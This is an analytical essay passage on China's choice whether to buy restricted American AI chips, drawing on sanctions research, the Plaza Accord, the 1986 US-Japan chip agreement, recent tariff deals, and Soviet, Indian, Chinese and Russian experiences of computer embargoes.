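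Views of what is fair also depend on who seems to have earned the advantage. When experimenters gave the proposer's role to players who did better in a quiz, equal splits became less common and proposers judged fairness in their own favour. American officials may think their country earned its lead in chips, and so regard any sale as generous. Chinese officials who regard the controls as illegitimate will judge the same sale differently.

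The ultimatum game is only a loose guide to how governments behave. Its players divide small sums they were given, and a rejection leaves both players with nothing, whereas a state that refuses chips can still make some of its own.

### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these reasons combine. The numbers represent gains to the whole country in arbitrary units. "Now" means the next year or two, and "later" means the several years after that. The probability that the supplier cuts off sales before the later period is q.

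| Course | Now | Later | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy everything on offer | 10 | 10 if supply continues, −20 if it stops | 20 − 30q |
| Buy in part | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Refuse | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The total for buying everything comes from weighting the two later outcomes by their probabilities:

10 + 10(1 − q) − 20q = 20 − 30q

Buying everything is better than refusing if 20 − 30q is more than 12, which requires q to be below about 0.27, and better than partial purchase only if q is below about 0.23. Partial purchase yields 13 and refusal yields 12 whatever q is, so on these numbers a government should never refuse outright.

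That changes if imports take customers from home producers. If the lost sales slow the domestic industry so much that partial purchase yields 6 later instead of 8, the total for partial purchase falls to 11. Refusal is then better by one unit, unless q is low enough to justify buying everything.

Each number stands for something that evidence could help to set:

- The 10 now is the value of the models and services that imported chips make possible, minus their price. What companies will pay is a guide, and the tripled price of H200 servers on China's unofficial market suggests a high value.
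- The 12 later is the value of a home industry that has had the whole market to itself. Factory output, chip performance and the number of developers who have moved their software to Chinese chips would all bear on it.
- The −20 is the damage when supply stops after a country has neglected its own producers. ZTE's near-collapse in 2018 and Huawei's lost revenue in 2021 show what a cut-off did to single companies, though not to a whole economy.
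- The 8 or 6 depends on whether each imported chip replaces a Chinese one. While Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand, 8 is the better guess.

The record of American rules is the best evidence for q. Washington stopped sales of Nvidia chips to China three times between October 2022 and April 2025, though it later reversed the last of these bans. Woodward and Rogoyski note that cancelling the AI Diffusion Rule left the underlying laws in place, so Washington can impose new limits when it likes. It therefore seems too optimistic for China to assume a q below 0.27 over several years. If q is higher, buying everything is a poor choice, and whether China should buy some chips or refuse them all depends mainly on how many sales imports take from Chinese chipmakers.

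The table gives later gains the same weight as immediate ones, but developers racing to release better models may value later gains less. If later gains count for half as much, partial purchase is worth 8, even with the lost sales, and refusal is worth 6. Tencent and Alibaba face competitors every year, so they would give less weight to the distant future than a planning ministry does.

The calculation also treats a cut-off as an accident, when a supplier could threaten one to win concessions. A buyer that has come to depend on imports would lose 30 units if supply stopped (falling from 10 to −20), so it should be willing to make concessions worth up to 30 to prevent this. The supplier cannot credibly promise not to use this advantage, which is an example of Fearon's commitment problem, so dependence can harm the buyer even if the chips keep coming.

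### How often economic pressure succeeds

*Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* (Hufbauer, 2014) reports that sanctions succeeded in about a third of 224 episodes since 1914. Hufbauer and co-authors count an episode as a success when the country imposing sanctions achieved at least part of its aim and the sanctions contributed substantially to that result.

Pape rechecked an earlier version of the data, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only 5, or about 4% of all cases. He found that force had settled 18 of the 40. In another 8, he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Of the rest, 6 were not economic sanctions and 3 were unclear. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, disputed the recount in an exchange that includes Pape's reply, *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

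Much of the gap arises because the two sides ask different questions. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions work without military force, so he could not count cases that force decided. A government deciding whether to refuse wants to know what it might concede under all the pressure it faces, and Hufbauer's looser measure is closer to answering that question.

Success rates in Hufbauer's data vary widely around the average. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases where relations had been cordial beforehand and in 18% where they had been hostile, which fits Drezner's argument. The rate was 47% against democracies and 27% against autocracies. When the United States acted alone, it succeeded in 10 of 19 cases up to 1969 but in only 11 of 54 after that. Large, hostile and autocratic targets have tended to hold out, and China is all three from Washington's point of view.

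All these figures probably understate the power of economic pressure, because they leave out many of its easiest successes. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) explains that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede as soon as it is threatened. Countries therefore impose sanctions mostly on targets that have already decided to resist.

An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a country threatens sanctions 100 times, and 40 targets give in at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 15 of those give in later. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 25% (15 of 60), although threats and sanctions together worked 55% of the time.

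The figures for real sanctions are similar. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, review research that puts the success rate at about a quarter for imposed sanctions and over half when threats are also counted. Even the higher figure may leave out governments that avoided a dispute because they could guess the penalty. Johari Ghani's warning that Malaysian data-centre operators must follow American rules would be unlikely to appear in such data, though it shows economic pressure having an effect.

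The largest dataset, which Felbermayr and colleagues use, covers 1,547 sanctions cases from 1950 to 2023. It too has a weakness, because it judges success partly by what the governments imposing the sanctions announced, and a government that wants to end an embarrassing policy may say it worked even if it failed.

None of these rates applies directly to AI chips. Pape distinguishes sanctions, which aim to change a government's behaviour, from a "strategic embargo", which denies an adversary particular goods to hold back its military. The chip controls are closer to an embargo. Washington has not named a concession that would end them, so China is not rejecting a demand when it refuses to buy, and the controls could achieve their aim without China conceding anything.

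A target that resists sanctions successfully can still be worse off than if it had made a deal, so a high failure rate for sanctions doesn't show that the targets were wise to resist. Felbermayr and colleagues find that sanctions usually do large economic damage to the target, some of which persists after they end.

### How a refusal can be a mistake

Every argument for refusal depends on judgements that leaders can get wrong, as Russia's leaders did in Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Russia's leaders did not want a war in Asia, but they made no real concessions because they believed Japan was too weak to dare attack. Japan knew much more about both sides' forces than Russia did. Its chief of staff put the odds of victory at about even, and Japan attacked and won.

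Leaders may also be slow to correct such errors. Fearon argues that if rational leaders lacked information about the balance of strength, an opponent's firmness should sometimes make them less sure of winning, but he knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. Beijing could make a similar mistake if it treated each new American control as proof of hostility and never as a sign that Washington thinks China cannot yet replace the chips.

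The speed of domestic production is probably the easiest thing to overestimate, because officials responsible for self-reliance have reason to report progress and the companies they support have reason to promise it. If domestic chips arrive late in the example, so that refusal yields 8 later instead of 12, partial purchase yields 11 against refusal's 8, even with the lost sales, and buying everything beats refusal unless q exceeds 0.4. Felbermayr and colleagues cite evidence that sanctioned countries adapt, including output increases of up to 30% in some branches of Iranian farming. But farmers can switch crops within a season or two, while a chip factory takes years to build and longer to run well.

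An insult can also distort a government's judgement. Lutnick was speaking to an American audience and had good reason to stress how little China was getting. His remarks did not change the H20's performance, but they were evidence about American intentions. A careful government would have raised its estimate of q in response, but refusing the chip out of anger as well would count the same remarks twice.

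Historical examples can mislead governments in a similar way. Chinese officials often cite Japan's experience in the 1980s as proof that concessions to Washington lead to decline. Governments tend to remember the settlements that ended badly, just as scholars once judged sanctions by famous failures such as the American embargo on Cuba. Japan's experience supports the officials' conclusion only if its settlements with Washington caused its decline, and if China is now in a similar position to Japan in the 1980s.

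## What happened to states that accepted imposed trade settlements

An imposed settlement is a trade agreement that one side signs mainly because refusing would bring a worse penalty. The oldest examples in East Asia are the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century, in which foreign powers used war or the threat of it to fix the import duties of China and then Japan.

After losing the First Opium War, China signed the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842 while British warships stood ready to attack the city. It ceded Hong Kong Island, opened five ports and paid an indemnity. It also gave up the right to set its own tariffs, which later agreements held at about 5% for most imports. For more than 80 years, no Chinese government could protect a new industry with higher duties without the treaty powers' consent. The Nationalist government regained control of tariffs between 1928 and 1930, after unifying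 most of the country.

Japan lost control of its tariffs in 1858, and an 1866 agreement cut most of its duties to 5%. It regained partial control in 1899 and full control in 1911. By then it had built railways, cotton mills and a modern navy, so low fixed tariffs alone did not keep it from industrialising. China fared much worse, but it also lost more wars, paid larger indemnities and gave up territory, so the harm from its tariffs is hard to isolate. The treaties set no end date for the tariff limits, whereas Japan's 1986 chip agreement with the United States ran for five years.

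### The Plaza Accord

On 22 September 1985, finance ministers and central bankers from the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to bring down the dollar. High American interest rates had pushed it up, which made imports cheap for Americans and their exports expensive abroad. Congress was considering bills to restrict imports, and the Japanese government preferred a stronger yen to new barriers against its carmakers and electronics companies. VoxEU's *What should the US and China learn from the past US-Japan conflict?* says that Japanese officials also agreed the dollar was overvalued, and that the accord covered the mark, the franc and the pound as well as the yen.

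The yen had begun to rise before the meeting, and afterwards it rose much faster.

| Date | Yen per dollar (approximate) |
|---|---|
| February 1985 | 260 |
| September 1985, before the accord | 240 |
| End of 1985 | 200 |
| August 1986 | 155 |
| End of 1987 | 122 |

A Japanese company that sold a machine in the United States for $10,000 received 2.4 million yen before the 1985 Plaza Accord and 1.55 million eleven months later. It could raise its dollar price and lose customers, or accept about a third less in yen.

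To help exporters and slow the yen's rise, the Bank of Japan cut its discount rate, the rate at which it lent to commercial banks, from 5% in January 1986 to 2.5% in February 1987. It kept the rate at this record low until May 1989, although the economy was growing fast by then. Banks lent freely against land, and share prices and urban land prices roughly tripled in the second half of the decade. The Bank then raised the rate to 6% by the summer of 1990. Share prices collapsed, land prices followed, and banks were left with loans that borrowers could not repay. From 1993 to 2003, growth averaged just above 1% a year.

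### Whether the accord caused Japan's stagnation

Chinese officials commonly argue that Washington used the Plaza Accord to force up the yen and break a rival. Some commentators elsewhere agree that the accord did lasting damage. A column in the South China Morning Post claims that no economy could withstand a shock of that size, and that Japan adjusted only by giving up factory jobs and growth.

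Most economists put more blame on Japan's response to the strong yen. VoxEU argues that Japan's mistake was to resist the appreciation with loose monetary policy, so Chinese officials have learned nearly the opposite of the right lesson. Michael Pettis, an economist in Beijing, also rejected the usual Chinese account in South China Morning Post's *Japan's Past Has Lessons For Beijing* (2010). South China Morning Post's *As US mulls new Plaza Accord, China should learn from Japan’s fate* warns that officials who believe that account will repeat Japan's mistake by trying to cushion the economy against a stronger yuan.

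Japan's economy slowed only briefly after 1985, then boomed until the bubble burst. This timing supports the economists, because growth should have collapsed soon after 1985 if the strong yen had crippled Japan. Cheaper oil cut companies' costs in 1986, and exports remained an important source of growth even in the stagnant years.

In 2010 the IMF studied 28 cases over 50 years in which government policy reduced a large, lasting current account surplus, which roughly means that a country earns more abroad than it spends there. Growth was on average 0.4 percentage points higher in the three years after the change began than in the three years before, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A stronger currency tended to slow growth, but other policies often offset this. The Japan Times (2010) reported that the IMF also warned against keeping stimulus in place too long and cited Japan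 as an example of how hard it is to time the withdrawal.

Japan's case was too extreme for an average over 28 cases to be much of a guide to it, so West Germany is a better comparison. It signed the same accord, and by the end of 1987 the mark had risen from about 2.85 to the dollar to about 1.6, not far short of the yen's rise. But the German central bank started raising interest rates in mid-1988, nearly a year before Japan's, and West Germany had no bubble on the Japanese scale.

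*Did the Plaza Accord cause Japan's real estate bubble?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison statistically, using the synthetic control method. The method combines data from several other countries into an artificial "Japan" that tracks the real one before 1985, then measures how far the two diverge afterwards. The estimated effect on real house prices was small and statistically insignificant. This is evidence against the Chinese account, though the test did not cover shares, which were also central to the bubble.

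The accord still did measurable damage. In *How Rigid Labor Markets Shaped Japan's Response to the Plaza Accord*, the economist Hiroshi Kumanomido traced Japanese companies and cities from 1980 to 1999 and found that in industries that depended heavily on exports to the United States, sales fell by 8.4%, labour productivity by 4.5% and domestic employment by 3.8%. Companies moved some production to other Asian countries, and in the most exposed cities the share of jobs in manufacturing fell by 3.1 percentage points. These losses are substantial for the industries concerned, but they are far too small to explain two decades of national stagnation.

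The Chinese argument can be made stronger. Washington also wanted Japan to cut interest rates and spend more at home, so the United States had asked for some of what economists call Japan's own mistake. And American pressure may have done harm after the bubble burst. McKinnon, Ohno and Shirono argue that repeated trade disputes pushed the yen up and kept Japanese monetary policy too tight. They point out that when the yen fell from 80 to the dollar in April 1995 to 125 in May 1997, monetary policy eased and Japan had a modest recovery, until a tax increase cut it short.

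VoxEU instead attributes falling wages and prices mainly to slow growth and the central bank's failure to commit to stopping deflation. Japan could have raised interest rates in 1988, as West Germany did, and dealt with the banks' bad loans sooner. American pressure probably made those errors more likely, but it did not force Japan to hold rates at 2.5% for 27 months.

### The Semiconductor Agreement of 1986

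By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies dominated the market for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. American chipmakers complained that Japan kept them out of its home market and dumped chips abroad, selling them below a fair price. *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) describes how the US government built up pressure on Japan. The Commerce Department announced provisional anti-dumping duties of up to 188% on one kind of memory chip. The House of Representatives voted 408–5 for action if talks failed. An American negotiator told the Japanese that the cabinet was prepared to retaliate, apparently as a bluff.

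Japan gave way on most points just before the anti-dumping duties were due to become final, and Washington suspended the cases in return. The two governments signed the agreement on 2 September. It appears in *Arrangement Concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986), a notice from GATT, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization.

The agreement set minimum prices, or price floors, which worked as follows:

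1. Japanese exporters gave the Commerce Department data on their costs and their American sales.
2. Every quarter, the department used the data to calculate a minimum price for each company's chips.
3. The companies had to charge at least that much in the United States.
4. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) monitored prices in other countries, and pressed companies to cut output so that prices there would rise too. It had no legal power to order the cuts, but it could delay a company's export licences.

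The floors tended to be too high because they relied on old costs. Bown (2020), in *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war*, cites research which found that the cost of making a memory chip fell by about 20% each time a company's total output doubled. Suppose a chip costs $2.50 when the company reports its data, and the department adds an 8% profit:

2.50 × 1.08 = $2.70

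If the company's total output has doubled by the time the floor applies, the chip costs only $2.00 to make and earns a profit of 70 cents. The price floor let the Japanese manufacturer keep the price increase, most of which would have gone to the US Treasury under an import duty.

The price of a 256-kilobit chip in the United States nearly doubled within weeks of the first price floors. It fell again once better data were available, but then rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, partly because demand for computers had recovered. Japanese makers earned an estimated $1.2 billion in 1988 on the newer one-megabit chips alone. One rough estimate in Irwin's study puts the gains at $260 million for American chipmakers and $835 million for foreign ones, and the loss to American buyers at $1.2 billion.

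*The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin 1994) concludes that the agreement's price floors hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. The floors did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory more cheaply than their American rivals. Most American chipmakers had already left the DRAM business and did not return. Texas Instruments and Micron, which had stayed, did well.

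Samsung, which had entered the DRAM business in 1983 with technology licensed from Micron, also gained. The price floors did not bind it, so it could sell at the higher world price while MITI held back its largest competitors. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from roughly 8% in 1988 to 15% in 1989, though a change in customs categories makes the comparison inexact.

### The 20% share and the 1987 tariffs

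The agreement's other main provision was in a secret letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986). In it, the Japanese government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. It said that this "can be realized" and promised to encourage Japanese companies to buy foreign chips. American officials treated this as a commitment, but the Japanese government denied having guaranteed anything. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* later agreed that Japan had made no guarantee.

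The vague wording soon led to a dispute. Foreign companies had 8.5% of Japan's chip market just before the agreement and 8.6% at the end of 1986, and American chipmakers complained that cheap Japanese chips were still reaching other countries. On 17 April 1987, less than eight months after the signing, President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The tariffs covered less than 0.4% of American goods imports from Japan, but they were the first such action the United States had taken against Japan since the Second World War. Washington lifted the tariffs that punished dumping by November, but kept those on $165 million of goods until 1991 because of foreign companies' low market share.

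The 1991 renewal was milder in that it dropped the price floors, after American computer makers had organised against expensive memory chips. But it also moved the 20% figure from the secret letter into the main text, while stating that the figure was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". The foreign share reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992. Irwin attributes the increase mainly to MITI's pressure on buyers and to American companies' greater presence in Japan. When the share slipped to nearly 18% in mid-1993, Washington asked for emergency talks. The agreement expired in 1996, and the looser arrangement that replaced it had no market-share target.

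Japan's experience partly supports Beijing's warning that concessions invite more demands. Washington punished Japan within months of a settlement, renewed the target when it ran out, and then considered similar targets for other industries. In 1993 a MITI official told the Wall Street Journal that "we will never again negotiate a semiconductor-type arrangement". But the demands did not grow indefinitely, and American buyers helped remove the part that cost them most.

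### Why Japan's chip industry declined

Japanese companies' share of world chip sales peaked at about half in 1988, two years after the 1986 agreement, and fell to about a tenth by 2019. Chinese officials regard the agreement as the cause of the decline, but its price floors were bringing Japan's chipmakers unusually large profits when their share peaked. Bown reports that some of them spent the money on research and new factories.

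The market-share target cost them sales at home. Between 1986 and the end of 1992, foreign companies gained

20.2 − 8.5 = 11.7 percentage points

of the Japanese market. Even if Japanese makers would otherwise have kept all of this, the loss is much smaller than their later decline in the rest of the world.

Competition from South Korea did more damage. South Korea's share of the DRAM market grew from 5% to 40% and passed Japan's in 1998, according to *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement*. The agreement contributed to this indirectly because its price floors helped Samsung, but Samsung had entered the business three years earlier and kept growing after the floors ended in 1991. Samsung also faced American trade cases. In 1993, the South Korean government offered Washington a settlement modelled on Japan's, with monitored export prices and measurable growth in American sales. Washington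 rejected it at Micron's urging and imposed duties instead, but Samsung's was only 0.74%. South Korea was willing to accept terms like Japan's, and its industry flourished without them, which suggests that the terms were not decisive.

Japan's large electronics groups also missed the industry's shift toward separating chip design from manufacturing. They did both themselves, often for their own products. In 1987, Taiwan's government helped to found TSMC, which made chips that other companies had designed. Small American companies could then design chips without owning a factory and compete with groups many times their size. American companies also moved into microprocessors, which were more profitable than memory. The 1986 agreement did not stop Japanese companies from making the same changes. They remained strong in chipmaking machines and materials, for which the agreement set no price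 floors or sales targets.

### The Phase One deal of 2020

China has also accepted such a settlement. By the end of 2019, China and the first Trump administration had imposed new tariffs on more than $450 billion of trade between the two countries in their trade war. They signed the Phase One agreement on 15 January 2020. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than at 2017 levels, to protect intellectual property better and to open its financial markets further. The United States cancelled a planned round of tariffs and halved the 15% rate on about $120 billion of Chinese goods, but kept the 25% rate on roughly $250 billion.

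China's total purchases of the listed goods and services were meant to reach about $502 billion. They came to about $289 billion:

289 ÷ 502 ≈ 58%

China bought less than it would have if it had kept buying at its 2017 level. The pandemic was partly responsible, because it stopped most travel and cut demand for aircraft. China did better on some of the legal changes, including allowing full foreign ownership of securities firms, which it had largely planned already. The Biden administration complained about the missed purchases but imposed no new tariffs over them. In October 2025, nearly four years after the purchase period ended, the second Trump administration opened an investigation into China's compliance.

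The deal did not cripple China, which met little more than half of its largest promise and faced almost no penalty. But it also gave China no protection from export controls. Four months after the signing, BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC, and in December 2020 it put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List. Washington's willingness to escalate one dispute after settling another is probably the more useful lesson for a government deciding whether to accept American terms on chips.

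### The tariff deals of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Japan, South Korea and the European Union accepted tariffs of 15% on most of their exports to the United States to avoid higher ones.

| Partner | Tariff threatened | Tariff agreed | Largest promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 25% | 15% | $550 billion of investment |
| South Korea | 25% | 15% | $350 billion of investment |
| European Union | 30% | 15% | $750 billion of energy purchases and $600 billion of investment by 2028 |

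Japan's terms are unusually strict. The American president chooses the projects after consultations, and Japan then has 45 working days to provide the money. If it declines, Washington may raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The two countries share the proceeds equally until Japan has recovered an agreed amount, after which the United States takes 90%. In February 2026 they announced the first three projects, worth about $36 billion, or less than 7% of the total. The largest is a gas power station in Ohio.

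South Korea bargained for longer. Its $350 billion promise equalled more than 80% of its foreign currency reserves, and President Lee Jae-myung warned that paying it all in cash could cause a crisis like the one in 1997. In October 2025, Washington agreed to limit the cash part to $200 billion, at no more than $20 billion a year, with the rest going into shipbuilding. But in January 2026, Trump threatened to raise the tariff back to 25% because South Korea's parliament had not yet passed the necessary law.

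The EU promised the largest sums but has the least control over them. European companies, not the European Commission, decide how much American gas to buy and where to invest. Meeting the energy target would require spending about $250 billion a year, roughly three times what the EU spent on American energy in 2024. The European Parliament suspended its work on the deal in January 2026, after Trump threatened several European countries with new tariffs over Greenland.

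The following month, the US Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs. The three partners had made their promises partly to reduce duties that Washington had no legal power to impose. They still had reason to keep the deals, because the ruling left the separate tariffs on cars in place, and Japan's deal had cut the rate on its cars from 27.5% to 15%.

It is too early to say how these settlements will affect the economies that accepted them. South Korea's exports still grew, passing $700 billion for the first time in 2025, mainly because AI data centres needed so much memory. As in 1987, Washington threatened partners soon after they had settled.

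### How China's position differs from Japan's

Japan depended on the United States for its defence and sent it nearly 40% of its exports in the mid-1980s. It could hardly retaliate and had no other large market to turn to. China is not a US ally, sells the United States a much smaller share of its exports and can withhold rare earths. But Japan's position also had advantages. Irwin reports that the State Department and the National Security Council were reluctant to treat an ally as an unfair trader, and Japanese companies could go on buying American technology throughout the dispute. China can expect less restraint from the United States if a settlement goes wrong.

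China also has more control over its currency than Japan had in 1985. The yen floated, and Japan had already lifted many of its capital controls, so traders could drive the yen far beyond the level ministers intended. China's central bank sets a daily reference rate for the yuan, and the government restricts capital flows. A new Plaza Accord could therefore raise the yuan only about as fast as Beijing allowed.

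The Japanese and Chinese cases differ most in what Washington wants. In 1986, it wanted Japan to buy more American chips and charge more for its own, whereas now it refuses to let China buy the best American chips. American chipmakers led the campaign against Japan, but Bown describes them as reluctant participants in the conflict with China, which supplied more than a third of their revenue. Japan's chipmakers also led the world in memory when they accepted the agreement, so buying more American chips did not leave them dependent on a supplier that might cut them off. That risk is much greater for China because its chipmakers are behind. Japan's experience offers little guidance on this risk, and closer precedents are the states that the United States and its allies cut off from advanced computers.

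## What happened to states cut off from advanced computers

A state that loses access to advanced computers may catch up, fall behind or find another way to do the same work. The Soviet Union stayed years behind, although it copied IBM's machines and stole a great deal of Western technology. India built a usable supercomputer in three years from British parts. China lost its supply of Intel chips for supercomputers in 2015 and a year later had the world's fastest machine, built with Chinese processors. Russia has been unable to replace the chips it lost in 2022 and relies heavily on indirect imports.

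### The Soviet Union under CoCom

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members, which came to include Japan and most of NATO, met in Paris to agree on lists of goods, including computers, that none of them would sell to the bloc. But the agreement was informal, and members could ask for exceptions. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China, reports that exceptions ran into the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s.

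The Soviet Union's first stored-program electronic computer ran in 1951, two years after Britain's. The gap widened later in the decade, and *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman 1979) attributes much of it to Soviet choices. Soviet officials thought of computers as machines for scientific calculation, while American companies were selling them to offices for record-keeping. IBM built over 14,000 machines of one series between 1960 and 1963. The Soviet Union took about 15 years to build perhaps 3,000 of its most important model and that model's successor.

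In the mid-1960s IBM began selling System/360, a family of computers in which a program written for a small model also ran on the larger ones. IBM had built more than 35,000 of them by 1970. The Soviet Union tried to build its own such family, the Ural series, but probably produced fewer than 1,000 machines, and they handled office work badly.

In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, V. K. Levin, who led a related pilot project, describes the Soviet decision to copy IBM. In January 1967 a commission concluded that Soviet engineers should reproduce a foreign design exactly, so that foreign programs would run on it. Officials also considered licences from ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany, but the foreign currency did not arrive in time. They settled on IBM only at the end of 1969. Levin recalls that IBM's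 documentation was far more complete than its rivals', and that Soviet bookshops already sold translations of some of it. The embargo kept IBM out of the Soviet market but could not stop its manuals from getting in, because IBM had to distribute them worldwide.

The Soviet Union and its East European allies called the new family Ryad ("row"). They designed their own hardware to follow the same instructions as IBM's, rather than copying its circuits part by part. This let them use software that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars. Even so, Goodman found that the work took as long as IBM had needed to create the original.

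The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that Soviet Ryad models appeared seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts. For ordinary users, it added about four more years for the machines' scarcity, quality and cost. Even the first figure is a large gap. If performance doubles every two years, a rough rule for that period, a machine eight years behind has

1 ÷ 2⁴ = 1/16

of the power of the latest one.

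The Soviet military suffered less from computer shortages than civilian industry did. The CIA believed that the country had enough computers for important projects that needed only a few, and that everyone else faced shortages. It also suspected that Soviet factories made 0.1% to 1% as many microprocessors as non-communist companies, which shipped about 60 million in 1983. Low output held back quality too, because factories learn faster which steps ruin chips when they make millions of them.

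### Stolen technology and the cause of the Soviet lag

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up a directorate in 1963 to acquire Western technology, and by the early 1980s about 1,000 of its officers did this work. Time magazine reported that Ryad began after KGB agents apparently took an IBM 360 from West Germany. American and West German companies helped equip the most advanced Soviet chip plant. The Pentagon calculated, using documents from a KGB source, that such efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

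Possessing the equipment was not always enough. The CIA describes a factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, that a Japanese company built to make plated-wire memory, an older kind of computer memory. The company handed it over in December 1976, the year it stopped making the product itself. The plant had a capacity of 120 million bits a year, or 180 million in 18 months, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months:

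8 ÷ 180 ≈ 4%

The Japanese machines worked. The trouble was the poor quality of Soviet metals.

Historians still disagree about how much of the Soviet lag the embargo caused. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls and estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. It also cites Philip Hanson's study of Soviet technology imports, which concludes that CoCom "probably" constrained Soviet military power. Leese (2023) treats the computer embargo as an effective part of Ronald Reagan's strategy. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010) argues that shifts in Western controls during the 1960s changed Soviet policy.

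Others put more weight on the Soviet system. The historian Chris Miller argues that copying meant the country would stay behind, because Western technology had moved on by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a plant. In 1985 the CIA listed nine causes of the lag, all internal, including rigid planning, secrecy between institutes, and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information. Factory managers earned rewards for meeting quotas, so they had little reason to risk production on a new design or to help a customer whose computer had broken down.

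The Western embargo probably added a few years to a lag in computing that the Soviet economy would have produced anyway. CoCom, the body that coordinated the embargo, already existed when Soviet engineers built their first computer close to the state of the art, so the embargo alone cannot explain why they later fell so far behind. Japanese companies copied IBM's designs, as the Soviet Union did, and were much more successful, though they could also buy Western parts and sell abroad.

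### India's PARAM

India tried to buy an American supercomputer for weather forecasting in the mid-1980s. Its weather service did receive a machine from Cray, according to a March 1993 *Washington Post* article reproduced in Cray History's *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*. Indian engineers who wanted to use it for combat aircraft and missiles were turned away. *Supercomputing in India*, by the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), the state body that went on to build India's own supercomputers, simplifies these events by saying that the United States refused the sale.

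Cray also built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years about how to stop India from using it to design nuclear weapons, and in December 1992 India gave up waiting. Cray could not find another buyer for technology that was by then 11 years old.

India had meanwhile built its own supercomputer. The government founded C-DAC in 1988 and gave it about $10 million, the price of the Cray. Its first machine, the PARAM 8000, was ready in July 1991 after 300 person-years of work. C-DAC could not make a processor as fast as Cray's, so it divided each calculation among many small processors, up to 256 in its 1993 machines. The first PARAM used transputers, chips from the British company Inmos that were designed to work together. According to Geospatial World, a trade magazine, the American embargo did not cover them because they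 were British.

By 1993 the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered, and it cost $350,000. The comparison favours PARAM, because the Cray was an old design and many programs cannot be divided efficiently among hundreds of processors. Cray's best machines were still far ahead. But PARAM was good enough that universities in Canada, Britain and Germany bought it, and C-DAC eventually sold 30, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*. India's nuclear and defence laboratories also built supercomputers, and no foreign supplier could restrict how the laboratories used them.

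India had found a way around the embargo without catching up in chips. Later PARAMs used processors from the American companies Intel and Sun.

### China's supercomputers after 2015

In 2015 China had the world's fastest supercomputer, Tianhe-2, which ran on Intel chips. The US government refused Intel a licence to supply more chips for Tianhe-2 and an older machine. eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* reports that the government refused because it believed China was using the computers in work on nuclear explosives.

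In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking. It contained 40,960 Chinese-designed processors and ran at 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion calculations a second, on the ranking's standard test, compared with 33.9 petaflops for Tianhe-2. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, thinks the embargo probably did not affect TaihuLight's schedule, because the machine's designers already planned to use the new chip, though people often cite TaihuLight as proof that embargoes backfire. The designers had installed an earlier version of the chip in a supercomputer in 2011. The 2016 version was more than 20 times as fast, and about as fast as Intel's newest chip of the same kind.

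Tianhe-2 is a better test because it was the machine that lost its supplier. Feldman reports that observers expected an upgrade with Intel chips to bring it to about 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight was finished. Its engineers instead replaced the Intel accelerators, the chips that did most of the calculating, with a Chinese design called the Matrix-2000, but kept Intel's general-purpose processors. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator* (2017) reports a peak of 95 petaflops for the upgraded machine, which was due to be fully working by November 2017. The refusal therefore seems to have delayed the upgrade by about two years but left Tianhe-2 roughly as fast as it would have been with Intel chips.

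TaihuLight's main weakness for AI was its memory, which was an older, slower type and slightly smaller than that of Japan's K computer, a machine only about a ninth as fast. Its designers did not disclose the manufacturing process for its chips, and Chinese chipmakers could still buy most foreign equipment in 2016. TaihuLight is therefore evidence that China could design a fast processor, but not that it could make one with Chinese tools.

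### Russia since 2022

Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it lost access to its main foreign chip manufacturer, TSMC. TSMC had made chips for Russia's best-known processor designers, MCST and Baikal Electronics, but stopped supplying them when Taiwan joined the sanctions. No Russian factory could replace it. Baikal's server processor needed a 16-nanometre process, while Mikron, the largest Russian chipmaker, worked mostly at 90 nanometres and above. Leading companies had reached 90 nanometres around 2003.

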